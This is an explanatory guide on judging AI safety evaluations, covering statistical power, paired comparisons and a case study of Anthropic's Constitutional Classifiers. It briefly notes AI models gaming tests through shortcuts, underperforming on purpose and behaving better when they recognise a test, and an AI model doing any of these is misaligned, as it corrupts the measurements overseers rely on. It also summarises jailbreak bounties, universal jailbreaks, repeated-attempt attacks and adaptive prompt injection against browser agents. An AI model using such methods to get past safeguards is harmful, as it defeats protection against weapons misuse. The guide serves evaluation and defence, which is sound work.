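# How to make safety evaluation results credible to AI deployers

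## What deployers need to know before they trust a safety method

A safety evaluation tests how often, or how easily, an AI system does something harmful. Developers run some of these tests on their own systems and outside organisations run others, and the results inform decisions about which systems to release, buy or switch on. Many of the tests assess a safety method, which is a training procedure, filter, monitor or other measure meant to reduce harmful behaviour. The deployer is whoever decides to put the system or method into use, and is often not the one who ran the test.

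Suppose a pharmacy chain has a chatbot that answers customers' questions about medicines, and a supplier offers a filter that checks each answer and blocks the dangerous ones. In the supplier's test, the chatbot gave harmful answers to 10% of the questions without the filter and 5% with it, so the supplier reports that the filter halves harmful answers. The arithmetic is right, but the chain still does not know how many questions the supplier asked, whether anything else about the chatbot changed between the two runs, whether the test questions resemble those its customers ask, or whether the supplier left out a test with worse results.

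### What the two kinds of deployer can see

Deployers include laboratories that release their own models and companies or public bodies that use models built by others. A laboratory has its model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how the model behaves), the training data and the test questions. If its staff doubt a result, they can switch the safety method off, run everything again and read every answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that they also know which safety problems arose during development and how the model did on internal evaluations, and that outsiders generally do not.

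The customer usually has an interface and a document. The document is typically a model report, also called a model card or system card, in which a developer presents its safety tests of a new model (*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, 2025). Products built on top of models often come with less information. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for public information about 30 prominent AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with software tools and little supervision. They found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries on safety, and only four of the agents came with a safety evaluation of the agent itself. The team did no testing of its own, so an empty entry means that a diligent customer would have found no evidence, though the developer may have had some.

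Legal duties to pass on information help only partly. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) traces what the EU AI Act requires when an employer screens applicants with software built on another firm's model. The model's provider owes documentation to the software firm, the software firm owes instructions for use to the employer, and the employer sees the output. The employer therefore depends on two other firms for what it learns about the model, but it must explain the decision to an applicant who asks.

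The customer has one advantage, which is access to information about how the system performs in use. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) calls this downstream information, which includes operational logs, complaints and the experience of staff, and separates it from upstream information about how developers built and tested the system. The organisation that uses the system has access to downstream information, but often nobody collects it, even where a developer deploys its own model. A laboratory that knows a great deal about how its filter performs in tests may therefore know little about how it performs in use. The pharmacy chain cannot look inside the filter, but it can at least try it on its own customers' questions.

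### Baseline, treatment and control

A claim that a safety method improves a system is a comparison with a baseline, which is the same system either without the method or with the one currently in use. If a pharmacy chain already has a simple filter, it learns little about what a new filter would add from a comparison with no filter.

In a test of the filter, the filter is the treatment and the runs without it are the control. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, explain the logic with a hypothetical medical trial that randomly assigns patients to a new treatment or to standard care. After three years, 65% of the first group and 40% of the second are alive. That difference describes only these patients. Saying that the treatment would help other patients is an inference, which needs at least a statistical test. Calling the treatment superior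 also requires weighing its side effects and perhaps its cost. "Halves harmful answers" may describe only the answers tested, but it can easily be read as a claim that the filter is superior. A filter that blocked half of all answers at random would also halve the harmful ones, so the side effect to watch for is over-refusal, the blocking of harmless answers or requests.

A control is only useful if the safety method is the only important difference between it and the treatment. If another difference causes some or all of the gap in results, the comparison is confounded. For example, a supplier might test a chatbot without a filter in March and with one in June, after switching the chatbot to a newer model in May. The newer model might account for the whole improvement.

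A safety score can rise because a model became more capable, without any safety method at work. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined the results of a dozen general ability tests into one capability score per model. They found that on many safety benchmarks, the models that ranked high on capability also ranked high on safety. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversational questions then used to measure alignment with human preferences, the rank correlation with capability was 78.7% across chat models, and the correlation with the computing power used in training was 79.8%. These models are now old, and MT-Bench measures whether people like the answers rather than whether the answers are dangerous, so the figures do not carry over to the pharmacy's chatbot, though its safety score could rise for the same reason.

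A fair comparison of safety results needs to use the same measure as well as the same model. Comparing two-year survival under a new medical treatment with three-year survival under the old one would be misleading, and Chouldechova and colleagues argue that similar mismatches are common in comparisons of attack success rates. An attack success rate is the share of attempts to elicit forbidden behaviour that a judge (a person, a rule or another model) counts as successful. A rate from one attempt per request and a rate from the best of many attempts measure different things, even though both are percentages with the same name.

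### Four questions to ask of a result

Before trusting a safety method, a deployer needs to know whether the measured difference is real, whether the method caused it, whether it holds in their deployment, and whether they can believe the report.

What deployers need to know overlaps with existing requirements. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, reports that under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, model evaluations should demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Roughly, internal validity means that the test supports its conclusion within its own setting, external validity means that the result carries over to real use, and reproducibility means that someone who repeats the test gets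 the same result. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) collects practices that may promote these three qualities. None of them covers who ran the test or what they stood to gain, which is a serious omission for a customer who cannot repeat the test.

A measured difference may be due to chance or faulty scoring. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) draws on earlier statistical work to show that small evaluations have wide margins of error. Scoring is faulty if, for example, the supplier's automated judge marks every mention of an overdose as harmful. It will then count sensible warnings as harm, and the filter will appear to reduce harm by blocking them. The International Network therefore advises evaluators to check automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample.

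To test whether a safety method caused a result, a laboratory can run the same questions with the method on and off and change nothing else. A deployer can tell whether the supplier did this only if the report gives the model version and settings for both runs. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's department for innovation, science and economic development (ISED) asks evaluators to state these details.

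Whether a result holds in a particular deployment depends on how closely the test resembled that deployment. The International Network recommends that prompt format, interaction style and task difficulty approximate real use. The pharmacy's customers misspell drug names, write in several languages and ask follow-up questions, and a test of tidy single questions covers little of that. A model that recognises a test may also behave better in it than it does with customers. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, proposes a four-stage procedure for organisations to build assessments around their own goals, but it is a first draft, on which NIST took comments until 6 October 2026.

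Belief is the hardest of the four for a customer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) explains that companies have the access to assess their own systems but also a conflict of interest, while third parties may be free of the conflict but lack the access. A laboratory that deploys its own model has the same problem, because it faces commercial pressure to sign off early. One remedy is for outsiders to repeat the test. According to *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the developers' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, this may require a nearly identical version of the model and full documentation, from the exact prompts to the scoring rules, and these conditions are often difficult to achieve.

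Brundage and colleagues propose instead that auditors examine confidential material and publish conclusions, graded by how much the auditors had to take on trust. Customers could then share one independent assessment instead of each doing their own. Several of them work for organisations that carry out such assessments, though that does not make the argument wrong. The larger limitation is that their audits cover the companies that develop the most capable models but not companies that only deploy them. Such an audit could make a developer's claims more believable, but the pharmacy chain would still have to find out whether the filter works on its own customers.

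### Three kinds of claim

Different claims by evaluators also need different evidence. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) distinguishes three kinds of claim and pairs each with a type of test. The harness (the prompts, tools, memory and control software that testers use to run a model) is important because changing it can change the score.

| Claim | Appropriate test | Evidence to report |
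|---|---|---|
| Capability under strong elicitation: the system can do a certain kind of task when testers draw out its best performance | The strongest credible harness, with the tools and budget a capable user would reasonably have | Harness and tools, elicitation guidance, budget, cost and time, and why the set-up is a fair proxy for the capability |
| Controlled comparison: system A outperforms system B | Identical tasks, scoring and budget, with a shared harness or a fixed set of harnesses chosen beforehand | Tasks, tools, scoring method, harness, budget, cost and known limitations |
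| Safeguard robustness: the safeguards are sufficient against a given behaviour or attack | The strongest credible attack that the relevant adversary could mount | The behaviour at issue, safeguard configuration, elicitation strategy, harness, and budget or effort allowed |

The pharmacy's supplier has run a controlled comparison of the chatbot with and without its filter. Even a flawless comparison on ordinary questions would provide almost no evidence of how the filter holds up against a person who spends an evening trying to get round it. Testing that kind of robustness requires an attacker. A laboratory may have to test the model's capability first, since a model that cannot help with a dangerous task even when testers push it hard needs less protection against that task.

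For any of these claims, OpenAI wants evaluators to show how they checked for shortcuts that earn credit without the intended work, refusals that hide an ability, test answers that the model had already seen, faulty tasks, and deliberate underperformance. Correcting for these problems can change a result substantially. METR, a research organisation that estimates how long a task AI agents can complete, first put GPT-5.4's limit at about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers removed the successes that the model had obtained through shortcuts.

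OpenAI has a stake in how third parties evaluate its models, and the playbook is partly its advice to those evaluators. Some of that advice runs against the company's interest, since strong elicitation and strong attacks are likely to make its models look more dangerous. But the playbook would make disclosure of the details "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns", and does not specify who decides when such concerns apply.

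The playbook also sets aside claims about misalignment and propensity, meaning what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. This leaves out claims that a training method makes a model deceive its users less often, along with many of the other claims that a deployer would most like to check. Guidance elsewhere does not fill this gap. The International Network's document excludes both propensity tests and safeguard tests, and NIST acknowledged in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in January 2026 that consistent evaluation practices were only beginning to emerge.

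### Why publishing everything is not a full answer

Developers and evaluators have good reasons not to publish all of their questions, answers, filter rules and weights. Public test questions tend to end up in the training data of later models, which then do well on the test without being any safer. ISED considers it difficult to keep any public text out of training data, and warns that developers can also generate new training material from released questions. It concludes that only withholding a large part of a test set reduces the risk substantially, although evaluators still disagree about how much. NIST has set up a programme in which developers volunteer their models for tests on data that stays in a closed environment.

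Sharing model weights and safeguard details carries different risks. Weights are expensive to produce, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's filters. A full account of a successful attack tells readers how to repeat it, and a test of knowledge about biological weapons may contain the information the safeguards are meant to protect. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers already withhold details of how they think someone might use a model to build such weapons. They add that much of the confidential material takes expertise to interpret, so a customer who received it all might learn little from it.

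Even when a company has a legitimate reason for secrecy, a deployer cannot tell from outside whether it has withheld a dangerous detail or an embarrassing result. Companies can reduce this problem by disclosing more to some audiences than to others. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, recommends that developers omit sensitive details from the public report, give them to an independent third party, and include that party's statement in the report. ISED would have evaluators describe how they built and validated a secret dataset, possibly with made-up examples, and disclose their relationship with the developer. Under these practices, the pharmacy chain would not see the supplier's attack prompts, but it would learn how the supplier made and checked them and which outside body had read them.

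## A claim that harm was halved: how many test prompts it takes to show it

The pharmacy chain's supplier reports that harmful answers fell from 10% to 5%. Whether chance could explain the fall depends on how many questions the supplier asked and how often the chatbot gave harmful answers to begin with. A test of a few hundred questions will usually detect a halving from 10%, but many of the public test sets that developers cite are too small to detect a halving from 1%.

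### What common test sets can detect

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the safety method had no effect. By convention, a result is statistically significant if its p-value is below 5%. Statistical power is the probability of getting a significant result when the method does have an effect of a given size, and evaluators usually aim for 80%.

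Bandana Kaur calculated the power of eight test suites to detect a safety method that halves harmful answers from 1% of prompts to 0.5%, in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint of July 2026. Power was 14.9% for XSTest (250 prompts), 18.7% for HarmBench (400), 22.6% for AdvBench (520) and 59.3% for SafetyBench (2,100). A developer who used AdvBench to test a method that halves harm would therefore miss the effect more than three times in four. The effect is hard to detect because 1% of 520 prompts is only about five harmful answers, and halving that leaves two or three.

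Kaur finds that an evaluator needs about 3,679 prompts for each of the two systems to reach 80% power with a one-sided test, which looks only for an improvement. A two-sided test, which also allows for the method making things worse, needs 4,670 per system.

This is a single-author preprint from a company's research group, APIsec Research Labs, but anyone can check the sample size with a textbook formula. If p₁ and p₂ are the harm rates before and after, the number of prompts per arm is

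n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 1.645 corresponds to the 5% one-sided threshold and 0.842 to 80% power. Rates of 1% and 0.5% give 3,679. The supplier's 10% and 5% give about 340.

The percentages for the individual suites are less reliable. Kaur assumed the same harm rate for all eight, based on sparse published estimates, and the suites do not measure the same thing. XSTest's 250 prompts are harmless and measure over-refusal, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test, so the figures for AdvBench and HarmBench are the most relevant to a claim about harmful answers. Some public sets are larger than any of the eight. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) lists 5,694 items in AIR-Bench 2024, which would be enough even at a 1% harm rate if every item were independent.

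### Counting the prompts on which the two systems differ

The formula above treats the two sets of answers as separate samples, as if the supplier had tested the chatbot with one set of questions without the filter and a different set with it. Most evaluators use the same questions for both, which allows a paired comparison. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how to do this for language models, and much of the later work on the subject builds on it. Miller, who works at Anthropic, treats test questions as a random sample from a much larger pool, and recommends analysing the difference between the two systems on each question instead of the difference between their averages.

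When each answer is either harmful or harmless, the calculation is short. Let b be the number of prompts on which only the baseline gives a harmful answer, and c the number on which only the system with the safety method does. Score the first kind +1, the second kind −1, and every other prompt 0. Over n prompts, the average score is (b − c)/n, which is the reduction in the harm rate. The average of the squared scores is (b + c)/n, so the variance of the scores is (b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)². Dividing by n and taking the square root gives the standard error of the reduction:

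SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Suppose the supplier asks 500 questions and harmful answers fall from 30 to 20:

| | Harmful with filter | Harmless with filter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful without filter | 17 | 13 (b) | 30 |
| Harmless without filter | 3 (c) | 467 | 470 |
| Total | 20 | 480 | 500 |

The harm rate fell by 2 percentage points. If the results are treated as separate samples, the standard error of this drop is about 1.4 points and the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.7 to 4.7 points, so the filter may have had no effect. Pairing the results by prompt reduces the standard error to about 0.8 points and narrows the interval to between 0.4 and 3.6 points, which excludes zero.

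McNemar's test leads to the same conclusion more simply. If the filter had no effect, each of the 16 prompts whose outcome changed would be equally likely to change in either direction. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 13 to 3 would then be about 0.02, the same as for 16 coin tosses.

The filter therefore probably helps, but the supplier has not shown that it cuts harm by a third. Relative to the 6% baseline rate, the paired interval includes reductions from less than a tenth to more than half.

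A deployer can't calculate the paired interval or the p-value from the totals of 30 and 20 alone. If the two systems had failed on almost entirely different prompts, with b = 29 and c = 19, the totals would be the same, but the paired interval would again run from −0.7 to 4.7 points and the p-value would be about 0.19. A deployer should therefore ask for b and c, or for the result on every prompt.

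### When pairing reduces the number of prompts

Pairing helps to the extent that the two systems fail on the same prompts. In the case of a fall from 1% to 0.5%, the number of shared prompts needed for 80% power in a one-sided test is as follows:

| Share of the remaining failures that were also baseline failures | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| No more than chance would produce | about 3,679 |
| Half | about 2,470 |
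| All | about 1,343 |

The first two rows use the formula for the paired standard error. In the last row c is zero, and so few prompts change that an exact calculation is safer. If the method had no effect, four changed prompts would all be fixes about 6% of the time, and five about 3%, so a significant result needs at least five. Because the method fixes one prompt in 200, the test needs 1,343 prompts for an 80% chance of seeing at least five fixed.

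Which row applies depends partly on the method. If the supplier saves the chatbot's answers and runs the filter over them, the filter can remove harmful answers but can't add any, so c is zero. A model with new safety training writes new answers, and some may be harmful where the old ones were not. Even an unchanged model can answer the same prompt safely once and harmfully the next time.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this randomness in the answers from the randomness in the choice of questions. In most of Wang's paired comparisons, the answers were the larger source of noise. Evaluators can reduce this noise by sampling several answers to each question and averaging the scores. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, two models need to differ by about 11 percentage points for a significant result without pairing, about 8 with pairing, and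 2 to 4 with both pairing and averaging. Averaging does not make up for a narrow choice of questions. Miller also warns against lowering the model's temperature to make its answers less random, because this changes the behaviour being tested.

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared five small models on four ability tests and found that a paired analysis typically needed slightly less than half as many questions as an unpaired one, though the saving ranged from a quarter to four-fifths. An evaluator planning a safety test cannot assume the typical saving, because harmful answers may be rare, whereas models get many questions wrong on these ability tests.

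Kotawala also reports that three of five common formulas and calculators give a sample size that, after the usual adjustment for pairing, is only half of what the test needs. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) may contain a version of this mistake. Its researchers tested language models with and without a safety layer and fixed the sample size in advance. They planned for at least 197 risky conversations per model, enough to detect a change roughly equivalent to a rise from 50% to 60% in appropriate responses, and described the approach as conservative. By Kotawala's formula, 197 is enough only if the outcomes with and without the layer have a correlation of about 0.5 or more. If they are uncorrelated, the study needs about twice as many.

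### What zero failures prove

A supplier may instead report that the filtered chatbot gave no harmful answers. If the true harm rate is p, the probability of getting none on n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Kaur calculates that a system with a harm rate of one in a thousand would pass all 520 AdvBench prompts 59.4% of the time.

A test of n prompts that finds no harmful answers sets an upper limit on the harm rate of roughly 3/n at 95% confidence. The limit is 0.57%, or one in 174, for 520 prompts and 0.14% for 2,100, which still allows about 1,400 harmful answers per million. It applies only to questions like those in the test.

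Using a clean run as evidence that harm was halved takes a further step. Compare two possibilities: the harm rate is still p, or it has fallen to rp, where r is 0.5 for a halving. A clean run is more likely under the lower rate, and for small p the ratio of the two probabilities is about e^(−np(1 − r)). A deployer should multiply their odds that the system is still at the higher rate by this ratio. To bring those odds down to a fraction t of what they were, the evaluator needs

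n ≥ −ln(t) / (p(1 − r))

For a tenfold reduction in the odds (t = 0.1), this comes to about 460 prompts at a harm rate of 1%, 46,000 at one in 10,000, and 460,000 at one in 100,000. The right t depends on the stakes. If a deployer starts from even odds, and releasing an unsafe system would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, the deployer should use t = 0.01, which doubles the number of prompts in each case.

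Kaur assumes that 100,000 independent prompts is the practical maximum. Using ten times as many would only extend testing to harms ten times rarer. Nobody knows how often a given model would provide real help with a biological weapon, for example, and Kaur does not claim that the rate is too low for tests to measure. If it is, adding more prompts will not solve the problem, and the case for safety has to rest on other evidence.

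One option is to use a test that provokes failures much more often. Kaur gives the made-up example of an attack campaign that would succeed against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. A single failed campaign would then be as informative as about 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of one in a thousand. In practice, an evaluator would have to measure the success rate for unsafe systems on a model known to have the dangerous ability, and the rate for safe systems is harder to establish. If the campaign succeeded equally often against both, its failure would not help distinguish them, which is one reason an attack success rate is hard to interpret alone. A hundred attempts by one expert, each building on the last, still count as only one campaign. Kaur mentions trials with people, examination of a model's internal workings and structured expert judgement as other kinds of evidence, but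 offers no comparable formula for them.

### Related prompts and repeated answers

These sample sizes assume that each prompt adds independent information. But test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a system that fails on one version is more likely to fail on the others. The standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average size of a group of related prompts and ρ is the correlation within groups. With groups of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 500 prompts provide about as much information as 147 independent ones.

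Miller measured the effect on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The correct standard error was about three times as large as the one calculated as if all questions were independent.

Several responses to the same prompt also form a group. Kaur points to the model card for Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, which reports harmful responses to four of 328 prompts. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card does not give the number of harmful responses. The share of harmful responses, which matters more to users, is therefore unknown.

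Recent papers treat repeated answers differently. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) compares three models on ten prompts, collecting 2,460 answers from each model, but treats these as ten observations for the overall result. *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (2026) pairs runs by task and random seed for McNemar's test and adds a second test that keeps all runs of a task together. *Mind the GAP* (2026), a study of AI agents under different safety instructions, counts three runs of each set-up as independent in its main analysis. The researchers acknowledge that this makes the standard errors too small. When they kept only one run per set-up, 13 of 16 significant differences remained.

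The number of prompts a paired comparison needs depends heavily on whether the differences between the two systems are concentrated in certain groups of prompts. Kotawala examined the ten highest-ranked models on MMLU-Pro, an ability test with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. Two neighbouring models in the ranking differed by 6.6 points, and 432 independent questions would have been enough to detect that gap reliably. But the gap was concentrated in particular subjects, and correcting for this raised the requirement to 13,621 questions. Similarly, a filter might catch dangerous answers about overdoses but miss those about drug interactions. Testing it on a thousand more overdose questions would then reveal little about how well it works across the pharmacy's customers.

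### Several comparisons at once

Suppose the supplier tests the filter on 12 kinds of harm and highlights the one with a significant improvement. If the filter does nothing and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one significant result among the 12 is 46%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. The earlier p-value of 0.02 would still be significant if it came from one of two comparisons, but not one of three.

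*Mind the GAP* corrects for the number of comparisons. It planned 18 and accepted only p-values below 0.0028. Even before this correction, with about 252 observations per model and condition, the smallest difference it could reliably detect was 10 to 13 percentage points. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* does not correct its tests. Most of its large differences are so clear that a correction would not change the result, but one difference on a single prompt, with a p-value of 0.016, would not be significant after correcting for even the ten prompts.

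Large tests do not remove the problem. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) reanalysed a published ranking of nine models on MMLU, an ability test with 14,042 questions. The analysis corrected for all 36 possible pairs using the Holm method, which is somewhat less strict than Bonferroni. Three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were not significant after the correction, though each would have been significant in a single unpaired test. Chandrahas had only total scores and could not pair the models' answers, so a paired analysis might find more of the gaps significant.

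Kotawala calculates that the Bonferroni correction for 40 comparisons requires about 2.1 times as many prompts. A supplier can avoid most of this increase by naming one main comparison before the test, although picking the best of many methods afterwards raises other problems.

### Running a model against itself

A null test checks whether the error bars are right. The evaluator runs the same system twice and analyses the second run as if it were the safety method. The true difference is zero, so across many such comparisons, about one in 20 of the 95% intervals should exclude zero by chance. If many more do, the analysis has missed a source of noise.

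Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, ran this test on 40 model set-ups. One set of questions tested whether a model seeks resources or influence it does not need. Each question came in six paraphrases, which Kaplan kept together in the analysis, and the intervals excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases. For harmful requests, which had no paraphrases, the intervals never excluded zero. These results suggest that the error bars were about right, but showing that a test can detect real harm requires a comparison with a known difference.

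Some of the noise comes from the judge. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) used an AI judge to score the same answers twice on Arena-Hard, a test of chat quality. The total score moved by only about a point, but the outcome changed on 21.2% of prompts. In a paired safety test, changes like these would add to both b and c and widen the interval. Kaplan's judge had a simpler job, sorting answers into a few categories, and gave the same label 98.5% of the time.

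If the safety method is a training procedure, the null test should also repeat the training. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated the same training recipe with different random seeds and found that results varied about twice as much as the usual error bar would suggest. In Kaplan's study, by contrast, repeated training runs agreed within their intervals. A developer who compares one trained model with one baseline cannot know which case applies.

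Kaplan's results also show that a non-significant difference can be weak evidence that nothing changed. One model refused 87% of harmful requests before it was fine-tuned on correct medical advice and 79% afterwards. The test had only 35 requests, so this eight-point fall was not statistically significant. Across the comparisons for which Kaplan reports a limit, the smallest change the test could reliably detect ranged from 11 to 23 points.

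To support a claim that nothing got worse, the evaluator should state in advance how large a change would be acceptable, then check whether the whole 90% confidence interval for the change lies within that limit. An earlier paper by Kaplan, *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026), uses this procedure, called an equivalence test.

The pharmacy chain would need to test for over-refusal. Suppose that, out of 250 harmless questions, the chatbot refuses eight only with the filter and three only without it. The p-value is about 0.23, so the supplier could truthfully report no statistically significant increase in refusals. But the 90% confidence interval for the change in the refusal rate runs from a decrease of 0.2 percentage points to an increase of 4.2. If the chain can accept at most two extra refusals per hundred harmless questions,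 the test has not shown that the filter meets that limit.

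## A safeguard tested on and off: Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers do a similar job to the pharmacy supplier's filter, but they are meant to prevent a narrower and more serious danger, the use of Claude models for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic described them in a January 2025 paper and a successor system in another paper a year later. The two papers report attack success with and without the classifiers, refusals on real traffic, the computation required, and thousands of hours of human attempts to break them. Many of these figures describe different systems or quantities, even though they look comparable.

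### What the classifiers do

Claude's safety training makes it refuse dangerous requests, but people find jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get around its safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) focuses on universal jailbreaks, single strategies that work on most questions in a dangerous field. A jailbreak that works on only one question is much less useful, because making a weapon takes correct answers to many questions and a non-expert cannot tell which answers are wrong.

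The classifiers are language models trained to tell forbidden content from permitted content. An input classifier checks the user's message, an output classifier checks Claude's answer, and either can block the exchange. Anthropic starts with a "constitution", a plain-language list of forbidden topics, such as producing restricted chemicals, and permitted ones, such as school chemistry. A language model writes questions and answers of both kinds. Anthropic adds translated, reworded and disguised versions, then trains the classifiers on the result. The output classifier updates its score with every token (a word or part of a word), so users can read an answer as it appears and the system can stop it partway through.

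### What Anthropic tested in 2025

The abstract of the 2025 paper reports results for two different systems. More than 3,000 hours of human attacks produced no universal jailbreak of the "early" system, and the "enhanced" system increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points.

The human attackers tested an early prototype. Anthropic invited 405 people through HackerOne, a company that runs rewards programmes for finding security flaws, and about 183 took an active part. They had ten questions about weapons and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got all ten answered. Sharma and colleagues estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. None of the 113 reports submitted contained ten answers with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai,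 which made it impractical to deploy.

The enhanced system used a different constitution, covering only chemical weapons, and Anthropic tested it with automated attacks. Against a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 86% of the attacks succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the post that accompanied the paper.

Chance cannot explain a difference this large. The paper describes 5,681 held-out attacks, which used disguises absent from the training data. All of them targeted the same ten questions. If attacks on the same question had a correlation of 0.1, the full set would be equivalent to about 100 independent attacks, but the margins of error would still be only about 7 points around the 86% and 4 points around the 4.4%. The small number of questions is a greater limitation when applying the result to other questions.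 In the prototype test, four reports succeeded on the hardest question and more than 30 on the easiest.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to spend a week attacking a version of the classifiers designed to block questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions. Nobody obtained all eight answers in the first five days, but then four participants did, and Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks to be universal. Participants had two advantages that a real attacker would lack: an automated grader told them whether each answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic did not repair weaknesses during the week. Still, someone who read only about the prototype would believe that thousands of hours of attacks had found no universal jailbreak.

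### When two attack success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The first, conceptual coherence, requires the rates to estimate the same kind of quantity. Evaluators therefore have to specify what counts as success, which goals the attackers pursue, and the circumstances of the attacks, including how many attempts the attackers get. The second, measurement validity, requires the test prompts and the judge to measure that quantity accurately.

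Sharma and colleagues also ran a sample of the human attackers' prompts with and without the prototype's classifiers. The results look very different from those of the automated test:

| | Automated attacks, enhanced classifiers | Human attackers' prompts, prototype classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Success without classifiers | 86% | about 14% |
| Success with classifiers | 4.4% | 0.5% |
| Relative reduction | 95% | 96% |

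The two tests used different versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and very different attacks. For the automated test, Anthropic kept only prompts that worked on a model without safety training. The human attackers' prompts included failures, and a model without safety training answered only about 16% of all their prompts in sufficient detail. Sharma and colleagues think this is because participants had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the classifiers. To count as a success, an attack in the human test had to produce half the detail of an unguarded answer, while one in the automated test had to produce a quarter of that answer's topics and at least two distinct harmful ones.

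The comparison within each column is fair, and both columns show a reduction of about 95%. Comparing the 14% from one test with the 4.4% from the other would give a reduction of only about two-thirds.

The number of successful jailbreaks also depends on the definition of success. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026), the paper on the successor system, defines a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that obtains sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions. In nine reports from the 2025 prototype test, the attack obtained such answers to more than six of ten questions. By a similar standard, the prototype would have had nine serious failures instead of none.

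### How repeated attempts change the rate

If each attempt has a probability p of success and attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 1% and k = 392, this is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues took the figure of 392 from a published comparison of two attack methods, which reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The researchers who ran that comparison generated 392 responses to each request for the first method and scored the most promising one, but generated only one response to each request for the second. The difference in attempts could have produced much of the gap. In their own experiment on an older model, Chouldechova and colleagues found that repeating plain requests up to 50 times succeeded on 83% of them. The best of 17 specialised attack methods had a reported success rate of 88%, though with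 a slightly different judge.

The number of attempts also affects how good a safeguard looks. The following table applies the formula to an imaginary safeguard that lowers the chance of success per attempt from 1% to 0.1%:

| Attempts allowed per goal | Success without safeguard | Success with safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 64 | 47% | 6% |
| 392 | 98% | 32% |
| 5,000 | almost 100% | 99% |

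Depending on the row, a supplier could truthfully report that the safeguard prevents 90% of successful attacks, about two-thirds of them, or almost none.

A deployer cannot use the formula to convert a published average, because the formula assumes that every goal is equally difficult. If attacks always succeed on one goal in 100 and never on the other 99, the average success rate is also 1%, but it is still 1% after 392 attempts. The deployer therefore needs results for each goal to convert the rate. The formula also doesn't account for real attackers learning from their failures.

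*BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven AI agents that use web browsers against prompt injection, in which a web page contains text meant to take control of the agent. Fixed attack texts succeeded on 0.49% to 4% of tasks. When the researchers allowed up to 64 attempts and adapted the text each time, the success rate rose to between 31% and 95%.

The agents' safety ranking also reversed when the attacks were adapted. With fixed texts, the success rate was 0.49% against GPT-5.5 and 2.05% against Sonnet 5, so GPT-5.5 appeared about four times as safe. With adapted attacks, the rate was 65% against GPT-5.5 and 31% against Sonnet 5. The formula for independent attempts would have predicted about 27% and 73%, which puts the two models in the wrong order.

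However, an adaptive attack is not necessarily a strong one. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports initial experiments in which an AI attacker had ten turns and could see how its earlier attempts had failed, but did no better than ten independent repetitions of its first turn. Evaluators who rely on an adaptive attack should therefore check that it beats simple repetition.

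### Errors by the judge

Two rates can be the same kind of quantity and still mislead if the judge makes mistakes. Let α be the true attack success rate, t the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected measured rate is

measured rate = tα + f(1 − α)

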